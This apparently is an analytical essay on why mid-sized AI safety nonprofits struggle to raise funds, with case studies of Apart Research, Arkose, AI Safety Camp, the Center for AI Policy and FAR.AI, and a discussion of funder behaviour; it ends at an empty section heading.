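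*Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* advises new grantmakers that trying to pay only when nobody else will is generally uncooperative. It gives no rule for dividing the cost, but says it is often clear who should pay because funders have different niches. Waiting for someone else to pay should therefore do the most harm where the niches are unclear. The Long-Term Future Fund was the obvious funder for a $30,000 project, and Coefficient is the obvious funder for a $10 million organization, but a $1 million organization has no obvious funder.

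In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, someone at the fund guessed that if most of its grantees applied to Open Philanthropy instead, many would either wait months for an answer or soon hear that Open Philanthropy had no time and they should try funders like the Long-Term Future Fund. The writer was guessing as an outsider to Open Philanthropy, and later added that it might fund a small fraction of them.

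### Slow decisions and a monthly payroll

The audit group spends about $83,000 a month in its third year. Suppose it has a one-year grant, a decision on the next one takes five months, and it wants to give staff two months' notice if the application is rejected. It has to apply by the end of month five, when it has little to show for the current grant. With a three-year grant, it could wait until the end of month 29.

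Short grants also give an organization more chances to lose its funding. If each renewal has an 80 percent chance of success, an organization on one-year grants has a 64 percent chance of getting the two renewals it needs to reach the end of year three. With a three-year grant, it wouldn't need a renewal until then. Redwood and Epoch AI have commitments large enough to put off renewals like this. A late decision also hurts an individual researcher, but an organization may lose staff while it waits.

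Some delays happen because organizations grow. If a group's budget doubles in a year, its last grant can be too small long before it ends. Muehlhauser says Coefficient cannot investigate again every few months when an organization it recently funded finds a use for more money. Other organizations are waiting for a renewal or an expansion that nobody will have time to consider soon.

A grant approved late may be useless if the applicants have already taken other jobs. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient, told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major AI lab and got seed funding to start an organization. Both had other job offers, so she thinks the grant probably wouldn't have happened if Coefficient had moved more slowly.

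A director with three months of runway can warn funders that layoffs are coming, but this may backfire. JamesÖz, whose grants include work on animal welfare, says organizations lose credibility with him when they predict layoffs or collapse and neither happens after he declines to give more. Some of them may have been exaggerating, but others may have told the truth and then found another donor at the last minute. A funder who sees only that the organization survived can't tell which happened.

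### Why the projects get money and the organization does not

According to 80,000 Hours, a grantmaker who has decided that a team is promising can give it an unrestricted grant, pay for part of its work, or pay for a different project altogether. The grantmaker can also make further money depend on reaching certain milestones. Paying for one project is attractive if the funder likes it better than the rest of the organization's work. It can also be quicker to review, since the funder needn't evaluate everything else.

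Suppose the audit group's $1 million budget consists of $700,000 for audits and $300,000 for overhead, which covers its director, accounts, rent and fundraising. Several funders together pay for all the audits, and each lets 10 percent of its grant go to overhead, the limit in the Foresight Institute's latest call. The grants total about $778,000, including $78,000 for overhead. The group is still about $222,000 short, even though every audit is funded.

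Taking on more audits would increase the shortfall. If the group's projects and overhead both doubled, it would be $444,000 short. A researcher working alone has little overhead, and the largest grantees often have general support from Coefficient, so restricted grants probably cause the most trouble for organizations in between. A general support grant of $222,000 would cover the group's current shortfall. But a large funder would have to review the whole organization first, and because the grant is below the $360,000 floor, the review wouldn't be worth its cost.

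## Organizations that ran short of money

In 2025 Apart Research, much like the imaginary audit group, could raise money for particular research projects but struggled to pay for the organization that ran them. Arkose, AI Safety Camp and the Center for AI Policy have also appealed publicly for money since 2023, and two of these four organizations, counting Apart, have closed. Only Apart reports that a funder turned it down because of the size of its request.

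| Organization | Age at the appeal | Staff | Yearly budget | Sum sought | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apart Research | About 2.5 years | 8 full-time equivalents | $954,800 | $954,800 | Survived with about 4 full-time staff |
| Arkose | About 1.5 years | No figure | Over $200,000 | $200,000 | Closed in 2025 |
| AI Safety Camp | Over 5 years | 2 volunteers | $58,000–$313,000, depending on the plan | At least $28,000 | Survived |
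| Center for AI Policy | Almost 2 years | 10 | $1.6M | No fixed sum | Closed in 2025 |

The camp's row covers its first appeal, in the winter of 2023–24. Only Apart and the Center for AI Policy were clearly in the mid-stage range. Arkose was probably just below it, and the camp would have reached that range only with its most expensive plan.

### Apart Research

Apart Research looks for people with technical skills who are new to AI safety and helps them become researchers. It runs weekend research contests, gives promising teams about four weeks to develop their ideas, and supports some of them for another three to six months while they write papers. In its 2025 appeal, Apart counted more than 3,500 participants, 22 peer-reviewed papers and 26 people who had found places at other organizations.

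Apart asked for $954,800, enough to employ the equivalent of eight full-time staff for a year. Salaries came to $691,200, or about $86,000 per person. Another $156,000 would pay for program costs, mostly travel, and the remaining $107,600 for indirect costs, including a fee to its fiscal sponsor. Apart also named smaller targets of $477,400, which would let it continue until the end of 2025, and $238,700, which would let it continue for three months. If it raised only $120,000, it would have to cut back its staff and all its programs.

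Apart was seeking 40 percent more than the roughly $680,000 it had raised in the previous 12 months. Its earlier general support had mostly come in grants of $90,000 to $400,000. At its planned spending of about $80,000 a month, each would last about one to five months. Apart would therefore need at least three such grants a year, and its existing money would run out in June.

Apart Research depended mostly on Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund for general support. It had expected the Long-Term Future Fund to approve its application because it believed it had done better than planned with its last grant. According to Apart, the grantmaker handling the application ranked it second among all their proposals, but the fund was short of money and the request was too large.

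Apart doesn't say how much it requested. A $300,000 request would have been 5 or 6 percent of what the fund gave away in 2024 but a quarter of what it gave away in 2025, so Apart's request was too large partly because the fund had shrunk.

Apart's dealings with Open Philanthropy are harder to interpret. Apart complains of shallow reviews and of limited engagement throughout its history. It usually learned of funders' doubts only after they had made their decisions, so it could not respond. Open Philanthropy's grantmakers were certainly short of time, and Hazell saw them turn down proposals for that reason. But grantmakers also have little reason to engage with a proposal they have already judged to be below the bar. Money was not the constraint, since Open Philanthropy doubled its AI safety commitments that year.

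Apart found restricted money much easier to raise. It had enough for specific research projects, and names OpenAI's nonprofit, the Foresight Institute, Schmidt Sciences and private companies as sources of such grants. But its main aim is to find and train researchers around the world, and few funders pay for that. Apart also believes that groups with a single technical agenda raise money more easily. It could have moved towards topics with open calls for proposals, but it preferred to work on topics that others neglect. A smaller Apart would have had the same short list of funders, though each grant would have covered more of its budget.

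Apart's funding grew from 2022 to 2024, and it expanded as though that growth would continue. It now thinks it might have done better to stay at its mid-2024 size for longer. By its own account, it treated past grants as a forecast of future ones, didn't keep track of which foundations were running low on money, spent too little time with funders in San Francisco and London, and told too few people in the field about its results. It also says it should have approached donors outside AI safety, though winning them over usually takes about two years.

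Apart Research was also changing its leadership. Esben Kran, a co-founder, was building a for-profit sister organization called Seldon. According to Apart, he had become chairman and was serving as interim chief executive while he and the board looked for a successor. A funder might reasonably have waited to see who would take over, regardless of how much Apart requested.

Some of Apart's difficulties were common among nonprofits. It points out that charities in other fields employ teams to raise money, and that funders such as the Ford Foundation can take a year to answer and then give no feedback. It also compares being turned down to Amazon's rejection by many investors. Funders do make mistakes, but most companies that investors reject never become as successful as Amazon.

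In November 2025, Apart Research reported that it had about four full-time staff, half the number it had hoped to pay for. It didn't say how much the campaign had raised. Its events had recovered well and now had more than 5,000 participants, over 1,000 of them from a hackathon with BlueDot Impact. Its count of research fellows had stayed at 105 since the spring. Unless that figure was out of date, the longer and more expensive part of its program had stalled. Apart said it was working at capacity, and it was seeking $80,000 to $100,000 for each of several new hires.

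Of the four cases, Apart's most closely matches the alleged gap. A small fund liked the proposal but couldn't afford it, and the largest funder took little interest. Nobody outside Open Philanthropy knows whether its staff would have looked more closely at a request for $5 million.

### Arkose

Arkose tried to interest experienced machine learning researchers, such as professors, in AI safety. It emailed 200 to 500 of them a week, and about 2 percent responded. Calls with those who booked one lasted 37 minutes on average. Between December 2023 and June 2025, Arkose spoke with 311 people.

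In its appeal, Arkose asked for $200,000. Together with the little money it had left, this would pay for another year and 300 to 800 more calls, or at least $250 to $670 a call. Several funders had told Arkose that it fell just short of their bar for funding.

Because funders set the bar per dollar, asking for a different sum would not by itself have changed their decision. If they were right, Arkose's closure was a small loss, because the money went to slightly better work. But when a proposal is so close to the bar, a small error in the estimate can decide whether the organization survives.

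The evidence left considerable uncertainty about Arkose's effectiveness. Of the 311 people it called, about 52 percent filled in a survey straight afterwards, and 78 percent of those, or about 126 people, said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. Some of the 149 who didn't answer may have benefited too, although people who liked the call were probably more likely to respond. Arkose kept part of its evidence private to protect the people it had spoken to.

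When Arkose announced its closure, it said it had applied over the previous year to all the major funders interested in AI safety fieldbuilding and to several minor ones. It had received very little feedback, and often none. Arkose guessed that funders worried about putting senior researchers off with a bad first impression. It could have redesigned its program to please funders, but it had little money left and didn't know what they wanted.

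Small donors couldn't easily rescue Arkose. One reader of its appeal on Manifund was interested in pledging $8,000 if the total came close to the target. Reaching $200,000 would have taken 25 such donors, and none had much reason to give unless the others did. Arkose therefore planned to collect donations only if the combined offers were enough to keep it going.

A year's delay might have helped more. Coefficient gave much more to AI safety in 2026, and if that lowered its funding bar even slightly, a proposal like Arkose's could have passed.

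### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp is much older than the other three. Since 2018 it has put newcomers in teams to work on AI safety projects. The program now runs online for about three months, and participants do it alongside a job or degree. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, had funded some of the camp's earlier grants. The camp set aside $255,000 in case it had to return this money, and stopped paying its three staff. Two of them ran the ninth edition as volunteers.

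While that edition was under way, AI Safety Camp warned that there would be no tenth without new money. One donor had given €5,000, and five others had offered $7,000 through Manifund. They would get their $7,000 back unless the camp raised another $21,000. The camp did find enough for a cheap version of the tenth edition, and in December 2024 it appealed again. Remmelt, Linsefors and Kralisch (2024), in *Funding Case*, set out what different sums would buy for the eleventh edition:

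| Sum raised | What it would pay for | Average per project |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 10 projects, without a full program | $1,500 |
| $40,000 | 25 projects | $1,600 |
| $70,000 | 35 projects and a third organizer | $2,000 |
| $300,000 | 40 projects, with stipends | $7,500 |

AI Safety Camp scheduled this edition for January to April 2026, and by then it was already raising money for a twelfth. It wanted $126,000 for basic costs and up to $180,000 to plan further ahead. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had promised to match donations until March 31 and had $50,000 left for this, so $76,000 from donors would have been enough for the basic costs. *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen's post on Manifund, set a minimum of $20,000 and a goal of $90,000.

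The camp had to appeal for money three times in just over two years, even though it was willing to accept $15,000, which is well within the range of the small funds. The size of these requests therefore can't explain its troubles.

Oliver Habryka, who evaluated the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, gave a different reason, which a reader copied into the discussion of the camp's first appeal. He had looked at the project leaders for what he thought was the 2023 program, and was unexcited by almost all of them and by their research directions. He considered funding only the teams he liked, but there were so few that he recommended against a grant. He still thought well of the fund's grants to earlier camps, but the camp had come to rely more heavily on its project leaders, and he thought they had become much worse.

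The donor who gave €5,000 disagreed. He had taken part in 2022, was still working on the same research at Apollo Research, and thought that four of the six people on his team there were alumni. His experience is only one case against Habryka's low opinion of the camps after 2021. If his colleagues attended before then, their success is consistent with Habryka's view.

Another reader thought there was a more than 30 percent chance that funders had a good reason to refuse. He noted that the camp's list of papers included only two from 2022 or later, and that MATS had become the more prestigious program. Linda Linsefors, one of the organizers, replied that the camp was meant for people whom selective programs miss or who can't leave their jobs. The camp also measured success by what people did afterwards rather than by papers. In an assessment commissioned by the camp, Arb Research gave a preliminary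 cost estimate of $12,000 to $30,000 per new AI safety researcher. Even if that is right, the value of the spending depends on how good the researchers are and whether they would have entered the field anyway.

The type of work may also have put off some funders. Remmelt Ellen, the other organizer, believes that nobody can make very advanced AI safe, and his part of the camp takes only projects that aim to stop AI progress. He had also publicly criticized Open Philanthropy for supporting AI companies. By 2024 the camp had unsuccessfully asked for money to replace the FTX funds, but it had not applied to Open Philanthropy's regular grant programs, which it thought were a poor fit. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, may therefore never have properly considered the camp.

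### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied the US Congress for laws requiring independent audits of the most advanced AI systems. Four volunteers launched it in June 2023, and it reached its full team of ten in January 2025. Four months later, its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, announced that it would close within 30 days unless it found more money. CAIP was spending about $133,000 a month, or $1.6 million a year, and had $150,000 in reserve.

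In 2024 CAIP raised money easily. Several donors wrote six-figure checks after a half-hour call. Green-Lowe estimated that it took him about 80 hours to recruit an employee and one hour to raise the money to pay that employee for a year. In 2025 six organizations and two individuals turned him down or ignored him: Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scott Alexander and JueYan Zhang. None gave him a specific criticism of CAIP's work. They said they had more promising options, that politics no longer seemed a good way to promote AI safety, or that other people had advised them against CAIP.

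None of these reasons concerns the size of the budget. A funder who thought $1.6 million was too much could have offered $200,000, as donors had in 2024, but all eight gave nothing. That amount would have paid the team for only six weeks, though, so a funder who expected the others to refuse had reason to think it would just postpone the closure.

CAIP's political advocacy explains its shortage of money better than its size does. CAIP was a 501(c)(4), a type of US nonprofit that can lobby for particular laws and endorse candidates. Donors can't deduct gifts to these groups from their taxes, and many foundations don't fund them. Green-Lowe also reported that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had decided to limit its funding of 501(c)(4)s. A reader who worked in government relations thought that press coverage linking advocacy groups to their funders might have worried donors. Another suggested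 that funders with ties to AI companies might avoid groups that want to slow those companies down, though he wasn't confident of this and noted that Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had supported CAIP.

Advocacy did not always rule out funding, however. Open Philanthropy had recommended a large contribution to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also lobbies in Washington. Funders may have wanted more confidence in a lobbying group than in a research group, because bad lobbying can turn politicians against the whole cause.

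They may also have had doubts about CAIP in particular. After it closed, several people who knew the funders well blamed its difficulties mainly on its own shortcomings. The most common criticism was that it had hired too quickly and put people in jobs that didn't suit them. This fits Green-Lowe's account that in 2024 he was hiring suitable people as fast as he could find them. Much of the original team had left soon after the first professional staff arrived. CAIP had held 406 meetings with congressional staff, and three offices had accepted its changes to draft bills, but none of those bills became law.

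Green-Lowe denies that he budgeted badly. He had chosen a team size that seemed cautious given the money available in 2024, and then funding fell by more than half. Apart had similarly relied on its 2024 funding. Hiring permanent staff on short grants is risky when donors can change their minds within a year.

When CAIP made its appeal, its reserve was enough to last only until the end of May. It still had five possible sources of money, but most of them were too slow. The Future of Life Institute would announce its decision in June, the Survival and Flourishing Fund would probably not pay until September or October, and money from the Siegel Foundation would arrive near the end of the year, if at all. Keeping the team from June through September would have cost another $530,000.

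### Sorting the cases by cause

In the table below, "stated" means that a funder gave the reason or that the organization said a funder did. The other entries are judgments based on the circumstances.

| Organization | Size of request | Funder's bar | Type of work | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apart Research | Stated | Possible | Likely | Stated |
| Arkose | No sign | Stated | Possible | Possible |
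| AI Safety Camp | No sign | Stated | Likely | Likely in 2023 |
| Center for AI Policy | Unlikely | Stated | Stated | Likely |

These causes overlap. A funder who thinks lobbying does little good will estimate a low expected value per dollar for a lobbying group, so the group falls below the bar because of the type of work it does. The type of work is a separate cause only if the funder excludes a whole category, for example on its lawyers' advice. With Apart, the size of the request is hard to separate from its timing, because the same request might have been affordable a year earlier.

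An organization can also think a funder rejected its request for being the wrong size when the request actually fell below the funder's bar for good done per dollar. Suppose the bar is one unit of good per dollar and an organization asks for $950,000. The first $400,000 would pay for its best programs and do 1.5 units of good per dollar, and the remaining $550,000 would pay for an expansion that does 0.6. The whole request would then do about 0.98 units per dollar, just below the bar, so a funder would reject it but would have granted $400,000. The organization might conclude that funders dislike mid-sized requests, when the problem was that its expansion would do less good per dollar than its existing work. This could have happened to Apart, which wanted 40 percent more than it had raised the year before, but nothing it reports from its funders suggests that it did.

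The three crises of 2025 are also weaker evidence than three independent failures would be, because they happened within a few months of each other and involved many of the same funders. Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund appear in both Apart's account and CAIP's, and Arkose had applied to every major funder of fieldbuilding. A single decision, such as the Long-Term Future Fund's managers spending less time on the fund, could have hurt all three.

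Whether an organization survived may have depended on how far it could shrink. AI Safety Camp could run ten projects for $15,000, and Apart could keep its hackathons going with half the staff. Green-Lowe did not think CAIP could shrink in this way. It had two lobbyists for 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees, and he thought they would be ineffective without policy experts and organizers to support them. Arkose was seeking at least the $200,000 it needed for a year. Counting only closures would therefore miss organizations that lost half their staff or went unpaid.

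### Missing reasons and missing cases

Most public information about these refusals comes from the organizations, and they were all asking for donations when they wrote most of it. A director who wants readers to give has good reason to stress late replies and busy grantmakers rather than weak results. Even an honest director may not know why a proposal was refused, because a funder who thinks it is poor may find it kinder to say that it was too large or was nearly funded.

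Habryka's comment is the only detailed explanation from a funder's side. Without it, the camp would look like a successful program that lost its FTX money and couldn't replace it. Habryka was one evaluator judging one set of projects, so his comment doesn't settle whether the camp deserved a grant. But it suggests how much the sorting above might change if the people who turned down Apart, Arkose and CAIP also published their reasons.

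The organizations' warnings also deserve some skepticism. The camp said it would probably close if it failed to raise money, and Apart said it might have to disband its team. Both are still operating, according to their latest statements. They may have survived because the warnings helped them raise money, or because the danger was smaller than they feared.

Three of the four organizations that made public appeals recruited or trained people, and the fourth was a lobbying group. Apart had thousands of past participants who might donate or write testimonials, and AI Safety Camp had hundreds of alumni. None of the four was a research group like the imaginary one that audits AI models. Such a group has few people to appeal to, and if its work is confidential, it can't easily describe its results. When it runs out of money, its staff may take other jobs without publicly explaining why it closed.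 The sample also leaves out organizations that raise $800,000 without much trouble, since they have no reason to publish an appeal.

All the refusals described here happened in 2025 or earlier, before Coefficient's large increase and the first Lightcone Commons round, so an organization like Apart would face different funders today.

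## Organizations that grew through the middle range

In April 2025, when Apart Research had about two months of money left, Open Philanthropy gave $6.65 million to FAR.AI, another nonprofit that does research and draws new people into AI safety. Apart and FAR.AI were nearly the same age and had some of the same funders. FAR.AI has unusually good public records, which identify who paid for each stage of its growth. The records of Epoch AI and Apollo Research are thinner. Apollo grew by a different route.

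### FAR.AI, year by year

FAR.AI began as the Fund for Alignment Research. In October 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended $425,800 for salaries and equipment so that Ethan Perez could hire four engineers to study language models that behave in ways their developers did not intend. Perez led the group with Adam Gleave, Scott Emmons and Claudia Shi, according to *Introducing the Fund for Alignment Research*. At first the group was a project of a fiscal sponsor, Players Philanthropy Fund, and could not employ anyone directly. A job advertisement, *Operations Manager* (2022), offered a contract that might become regular employment once the group was independent. The group incorporated in October 2022, according to *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI's page of financial statements and policies.

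| Year | Income | Spending | Staff | Known Open Philanthropy grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | No figure | No figure | No figure | $426,000 for research |
| 2022 | $1.5M after incorporation | No full-year figure | No figure | $464,000 for research over 18 months, $625,000 general support, two of about $50,000 |
| 2023 | $8.1M | $2.8M | 12 | $280,000 for an office, $460,000 general support |
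| 2024 | $24.3M | $8.6M | 22 | $2.2M general support over three years, $1.8M for events over two, $1.7M for the office over three, $1.3M for research, $12M to regrant |
| 2025 | Over $30M in commitments | No figure | 15 researchers, with plans for more than 30 | $6.65M for events over two years, $28.7M for expansion over three |

The income and spending figures up to 2024 come from tax filings republished by Siviq. The grant figures come from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, including Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — General Support (2022)* and Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)*, and from Longterm Wiki's lists. Each multi-year grant appears under the year it was awarded.

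FAR.AI's first grant was above $300,000, so it started in the middle range and never had to build up from grants of $20,000 or $50,000. By the end of 2022, Open Philanthropy had awarded it about $1.6 million in five grants. In 2023, its first full year as an independent organization, it spent $2.8 million. It was therefore a mid-stage organization for only a year or two.

Open Philanthropy was not FAR.AI's only early funder. Grantable's *Far Ai Inc*, which compiles grants from funders' tax filings, lists three payments for 2022: $625,000 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, $524,000 from Founders Pledge and $300,000 from FAR.AI's old fiscal sponsor. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation manages donor-advised funds, accounts from which donors recommend grants, and the filings name only the charity that holds the account. Its payment is probably Open Philanthropy's general support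 grant from that December, which was also exactly $625,000. The sponsor may have been holding the $300,000 for FAR.AI.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund seems to have done more than Open Philanthropy to take FAR.AI past $2 million. Longterm Wiki's *FAR AI — AI Safety Regranting* lists three general support grants from 2023, of about $2 million, $1.1 million and $464,000, that appear to be from that fund. They total about $3.6 million, nearly five times the $740,000 in known Open Philanthropy grants that year. If the three grants did come from the fund, FAR.AI got through the middle range with two large funders, one of which gave most of its money without restrictions.

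FAR.AI also never waited long for its next grant. The longest interval between its known Open Philanthropy awards was the ten months between the first and second, and later awards overlapped. For example, the $625,000 in general support arrived four months into an 18-month research grant. From 2024 on, the largest grants lasted two or three years.

Even so, FAR.AI wanted more money than it had. In December 2023 it hoped to add up to five technical staff within a year, but *What’s New at FAR.AI* (2023) explains that secured funding would comfortably cover only one or two. At the end of that month it had $5.3 million in unrestricted net assets, enough for almost two years at its 2023 rate of spending but about seven months at its 2024 rate. A shortage of money may have slowed its hiring, but FAR.AI was in no danger of closing. Apart, by contrast, relied on grants that lasted a few months each.

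### How much of FAR.AI's growth was its own

FAR.AI's income of $24.3 million in 2024 overstates what it had for its own staff, because that figure probably includes the $12 million that Open Philanthropy gave it to pass on to other researchers. FAR.AI spent $1.46 million on grants that year and about $7.1 million on everything else, including projects for which it had become the fiscal sponsor. Its costs still grew very quickly.

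*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), which announced the 2025 commitments, lists five principal supporters: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund, which is supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But Coefficient's two 2025 grants add up to $35.3 million, more than the $30 million in the title. The Survival and Flourishing Fund contributed $919,000, including a $719,000 matching pledge. If the commitments totaled $40 million, Coefficient would have supplied 88 percent.

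FAR.AI expects diversified funding to help it withstand changes in the funding environment. Several funders might help it through a small cut, but they could not replace Coefficient. In 2025, Coefficient probably provided far more of FAR.AI's funding than the minority share that many other leading grantees aim for. FAR.AI's growth is better evidence that a large funder can support an organization than that a varied group of funders will.

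### Epoch AI, Apollo Research and Timaeus

Epoch AI also seems to have had a large funder from early on. Coefficient Giving says Epoch AI was founded in 2022. Coefficient gave it less than $34 million over the four years before the $68 million renewal of September 2026, an average of under $8.5 million a year. Coefficient was therefore probably funding Epoch AI while it was still small, although the average doesn't show how large the first grants were. The renewal is worth about $22.7 million a year.

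Apollo Research grew under a fiscal sponsor, which it left only in January 2026. A sponsored project's income usually appears in the sponsor's accounts, so tax filings are little help in reconstructing Apollo's early finances. By 2024 its budget was in the millions, so the $250,000 it received from the Survival and Flourishing Fund that year could have paid for only a small part of its work.

FAR.AI, and probably Epoch AI, had a large funder almost from the beginning. Timaeus's path is closer to the one a new organization without a large backer would have to take. Early support from two of Manifund's regrantors may have helped it win money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If so, small funders can help an organization get support from a larger funder.

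### Investors and paying customers

A charity has no shares to sell, so one that wants investors has to become a company or start one. Theorem, the former nonprofit that builds code-verification tools, took this route and now has the backing of Y Combinator, a program that invests in very young startups. It also had Coefficient's support. Software companies might pay for such tools for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk, which gives investors some hope of a return.

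Apollo Research became a public benefit corporation in January 2026. Apollo Research (2026) says it converted because market demand for its research and its evaluations of AI models was growing quickly, and it expected this to continue. It also set up a separate team to build safety products, starting with a tool for monitoring AI agents. By May, it had an office in San Francisco and was hiring for many roles. It can now sell shares, but the conversion alone does not show how much of Apollo's expansion investors paid for. It also does not show that grants were scarce, since an organization may convert because customers want its work.

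Customers can also create a conflict of interest. Apollo evaluates models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and companies that dislike its findings could switch to another evaluator. Its monitoring product, Watcher, could reduce this dependence because its buyers need not be AI developers. Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn*, a profile of Apollo's chief executive, describes Watcher as a tool that lets security and engineering managers observe and control their companies' coding agents. However, a product team needs attention from managers who could be working on research. Apollo introduced new governance mechanisms meant to keep the company to its mission, and these will matter most if the profitable work turns out to differ from the useful work.

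Becoming a company can also make donations harder to get, because individual donors in the United States generally cannot deduct gifts to a company. Some large funders, including Coefficient, will still consider funding public benefit corporations.

FAR.AI chose to remain a charity that sells some services. It limits revenue from for-profit AI developers, and from charities acting on their behalf, to 10 percent of its annual total. That limit would have allowed up to $2.4 million in 2024, when FAR.AI earned $429,000 from all its services. A mid-stage organization with an income of $1 million could earn $100,000 from these sources under the same rule. Selling services to AI companies therefore cannot replace grants for a small organization that wants this degree of independence. Arkose's calls to professors and the Center for AI Policy's lobbying would have been hard to sell at all.

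### Comparing them with the organizations that ran short

The type of work only partly explains which organizations grew. FAR.AI did technical research, and funders could assess the 13 papers it had produced by the end of 2023. But Open Philanthropy also funded its workshops, which were mainly for machine learning researchers, the same people Arkose was trying to reach. Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)* records the 2025 grant of about $3.3 million a year for these and other events, compared with the $200,000 that Arkose sought.

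That contrast fits the idea that a large funder finds small requests hardly worth reviewing, but also the simpler explanation that Open Philanthropy thought FAR.AI's events did more good per dollar. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building* shows that it gave $1.8 million over two years for the events in April 2024, so it had a year of results to review before increasing its support. Arkose's funders said it was just below their bar, which favours the second explanation, though the first could also be true of funders that never replied.

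FAR.AI is a counterexample to Apart's belief that groups with a single technical agenda raise money more easily. It deliberately pursued several research directions and added a coworking space and events. This variety may even have helped, because Open Philanthropy funded FAR.AI's research and events under different programs and so could support one part of the organization without judging the others.

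Location and connections probably mattered, though it is hard to say how much. FAR.AI works in Berkeley, and by late 2023 its office had about 40 members from FAR.AI and other groups, so its staff constantly met others in the field. Apart regretted spending too little time with funders in San Francisco and London. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, writes in *Adam Gleave* that he took his doctorate at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, and had worked at Google DeepMind. A funder could more easily find someone to vouch for him than for an unknown founder. But the doctorate and the job are also evidence of ability, so a funder that ignored connections might have made the same choice. Gleave now sits on the boards of METR, the London Initiative for Safe AI and the Safe AI Forum, and these connections may partly result from FAR.AI's success.

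FAR.AI and Apart differed most clearly in the terms of their grants. FAR.AI received several million dollars in general support, while Apart found restricted grants much easier to raise than general support. Even FAR.AI's restricted grant for events in 2025 covered staff and operating costs. Because its grants lasted two or three years, FAR.AI could also offer more stable jobs.

FAR.AI and Apart also needed funding at different times. FAR.AI received its first funding in 2021 and general support in 2022 and 2023, before the Long-Term Future Fund shrank. Apart had to replace its main grants in 2025. If the timing had been reversed, FAR.AI might have grown more slowly and Apart might have avoided a public appeal.

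### Survivorship bias

FAR.AI, Epoch AI and Apollo are on this list because they grew, which creates survivorship bias because the list omits organizations that failed. Even if all three had a well-connected founder, connections might matter much less for growth than these cases suggest, since thirty other organizations with well-connected founders might have closed after a year.

The records make the bias worse. FAR.AI has three years of tax filings and a long list of grants, but a project that closed while it still had a fiscal sponsor may have left no filing of its own, and grant databases do not list refusals. Organizations that published appeals, such as Apart and Arkose, are a partial exception, but most failures are probably much harder to find.

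Adding the failures would not solve the whole problem, because funders choose whom to support. Suppose there are 200 young organizations, half of them strong and half weak, and a large funder that is good at telling them apart gives early grants to 100. Strong organizations have an 80 percent chance of lasting five years and weak ones a 20 percent chance, whether or not they get this funder's money, because other donors would support them if it did not:

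| | Strong | Weak | Still operating after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early grant from the large funder | 80 | 20 | 64 + 4 = 68 |
| No such grant | 20 | 80 | 16 + 16 = 32 |

In this example, organizations with the grant survive more than twice as often, although the grant saved none of them. If instead every organization were equally good and the funder chose at random, the same difference, 68 percent versus 32 percent, would mean that the grant had saved about 36 of every 100 organizations that received it. An outsider who sees only which organizations got the grant and which survived cannot tell which case is true.

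Some visible signs of quality also appear only after an organization is funded. At the end of 2023, FAR.AI had three operations staff and the equivalent of one and a half people in communications. Grants paid for these staff, so a donor comparing FAR.AI with a struggling group could mistake some effects of funding for the reasons it was funded. Apart or Arkose might have looked just as professional with several million dollars.

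FAR.AI could not have planned for 30 researchers without large grants, but its history doesn't show whether Arkose would have grown with the same money. A better comparison would track many organizations that one funder had scored almost equally, some just above its bar for funding and some just below. Judging by its funders' account, Arkose would belong in the group just below.

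## Whether money or fundable organizations are scarcer

Arkose closed in 2025 after failing to raise $200,000. A year later, some funders expected the AI boom to produce more money for charity than existing organizations could spend. If they are right, the mid-stage funding gap may soon close by itself. Others think the smallest projects still lack money. The funding troubles of 2025 also suggest that an established organization can fail to raise enough money even while total funding for the field grows.

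### The case that organizations are scarce

When EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund in August 2026, it argued that the field could end up with many trained researchers and willing donors but too few employers. It reasoned that money achieves nothing until somebody uses it to hire people and run projects, which usually takes an organization. The field has plenty of courses, fellowships and research programs for individuals, but it does much less to get organizations started.

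Founders are scarce too, but EA Funds doesn't think their number is fixed. Most people who consider founding an organization have a safer job available, and they have to weigh it against months of fundraising that may fail. More of them would try if they could count on a quick first grant. On this view, money matters most before the large donations arrive. A new group that starts with $125,000 and doubles its budget every year reaches $1 million after three years and $16 million after seven, so a group founded in 2027 could use very little of the money available in 2028.

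Some charities can grow faster than that. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has been preparing for a charitable boom by stocking up on mobile phones, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Recipients need a phone to receive the transfer, and one costs about $15. An AI safety group that wants to double its work has to find more researchers and managers, and managers were already the bottleneck in the global health plans that Lewars reviewed.

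Not everyone accepts that organizations are scarce. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026), by a technology entrepreneur and the head of a career-training nonprofit, rejects the belief in tech circles that nonprofits lack the talent, speed and ambition to use such sums. It may be right about American social services, which have many established charities, but it is less convincing for AI safety, which has far fewer. *The third wave of philanthropy needs a new marketplace* agrees that philanthropy needs more people to allocate money and build organizations, but rejects the claim that everything depends on whether enough initiatives are "compelling to these funders". An organization can be good without appealing to the people who have the money.

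If fundable organizations are scarce, mid-stage ones should be especially valuable, because they already have staff and some results, which a new group would need years to acquire. When Apart Research shrank to half the staff it had hoped to pay for, the field lost some of the capacity that donors may want in 2027. EA Funds doesn't draw this conclusion, because it believes institutional funders already serve established organizations well.

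### How much money may be coming

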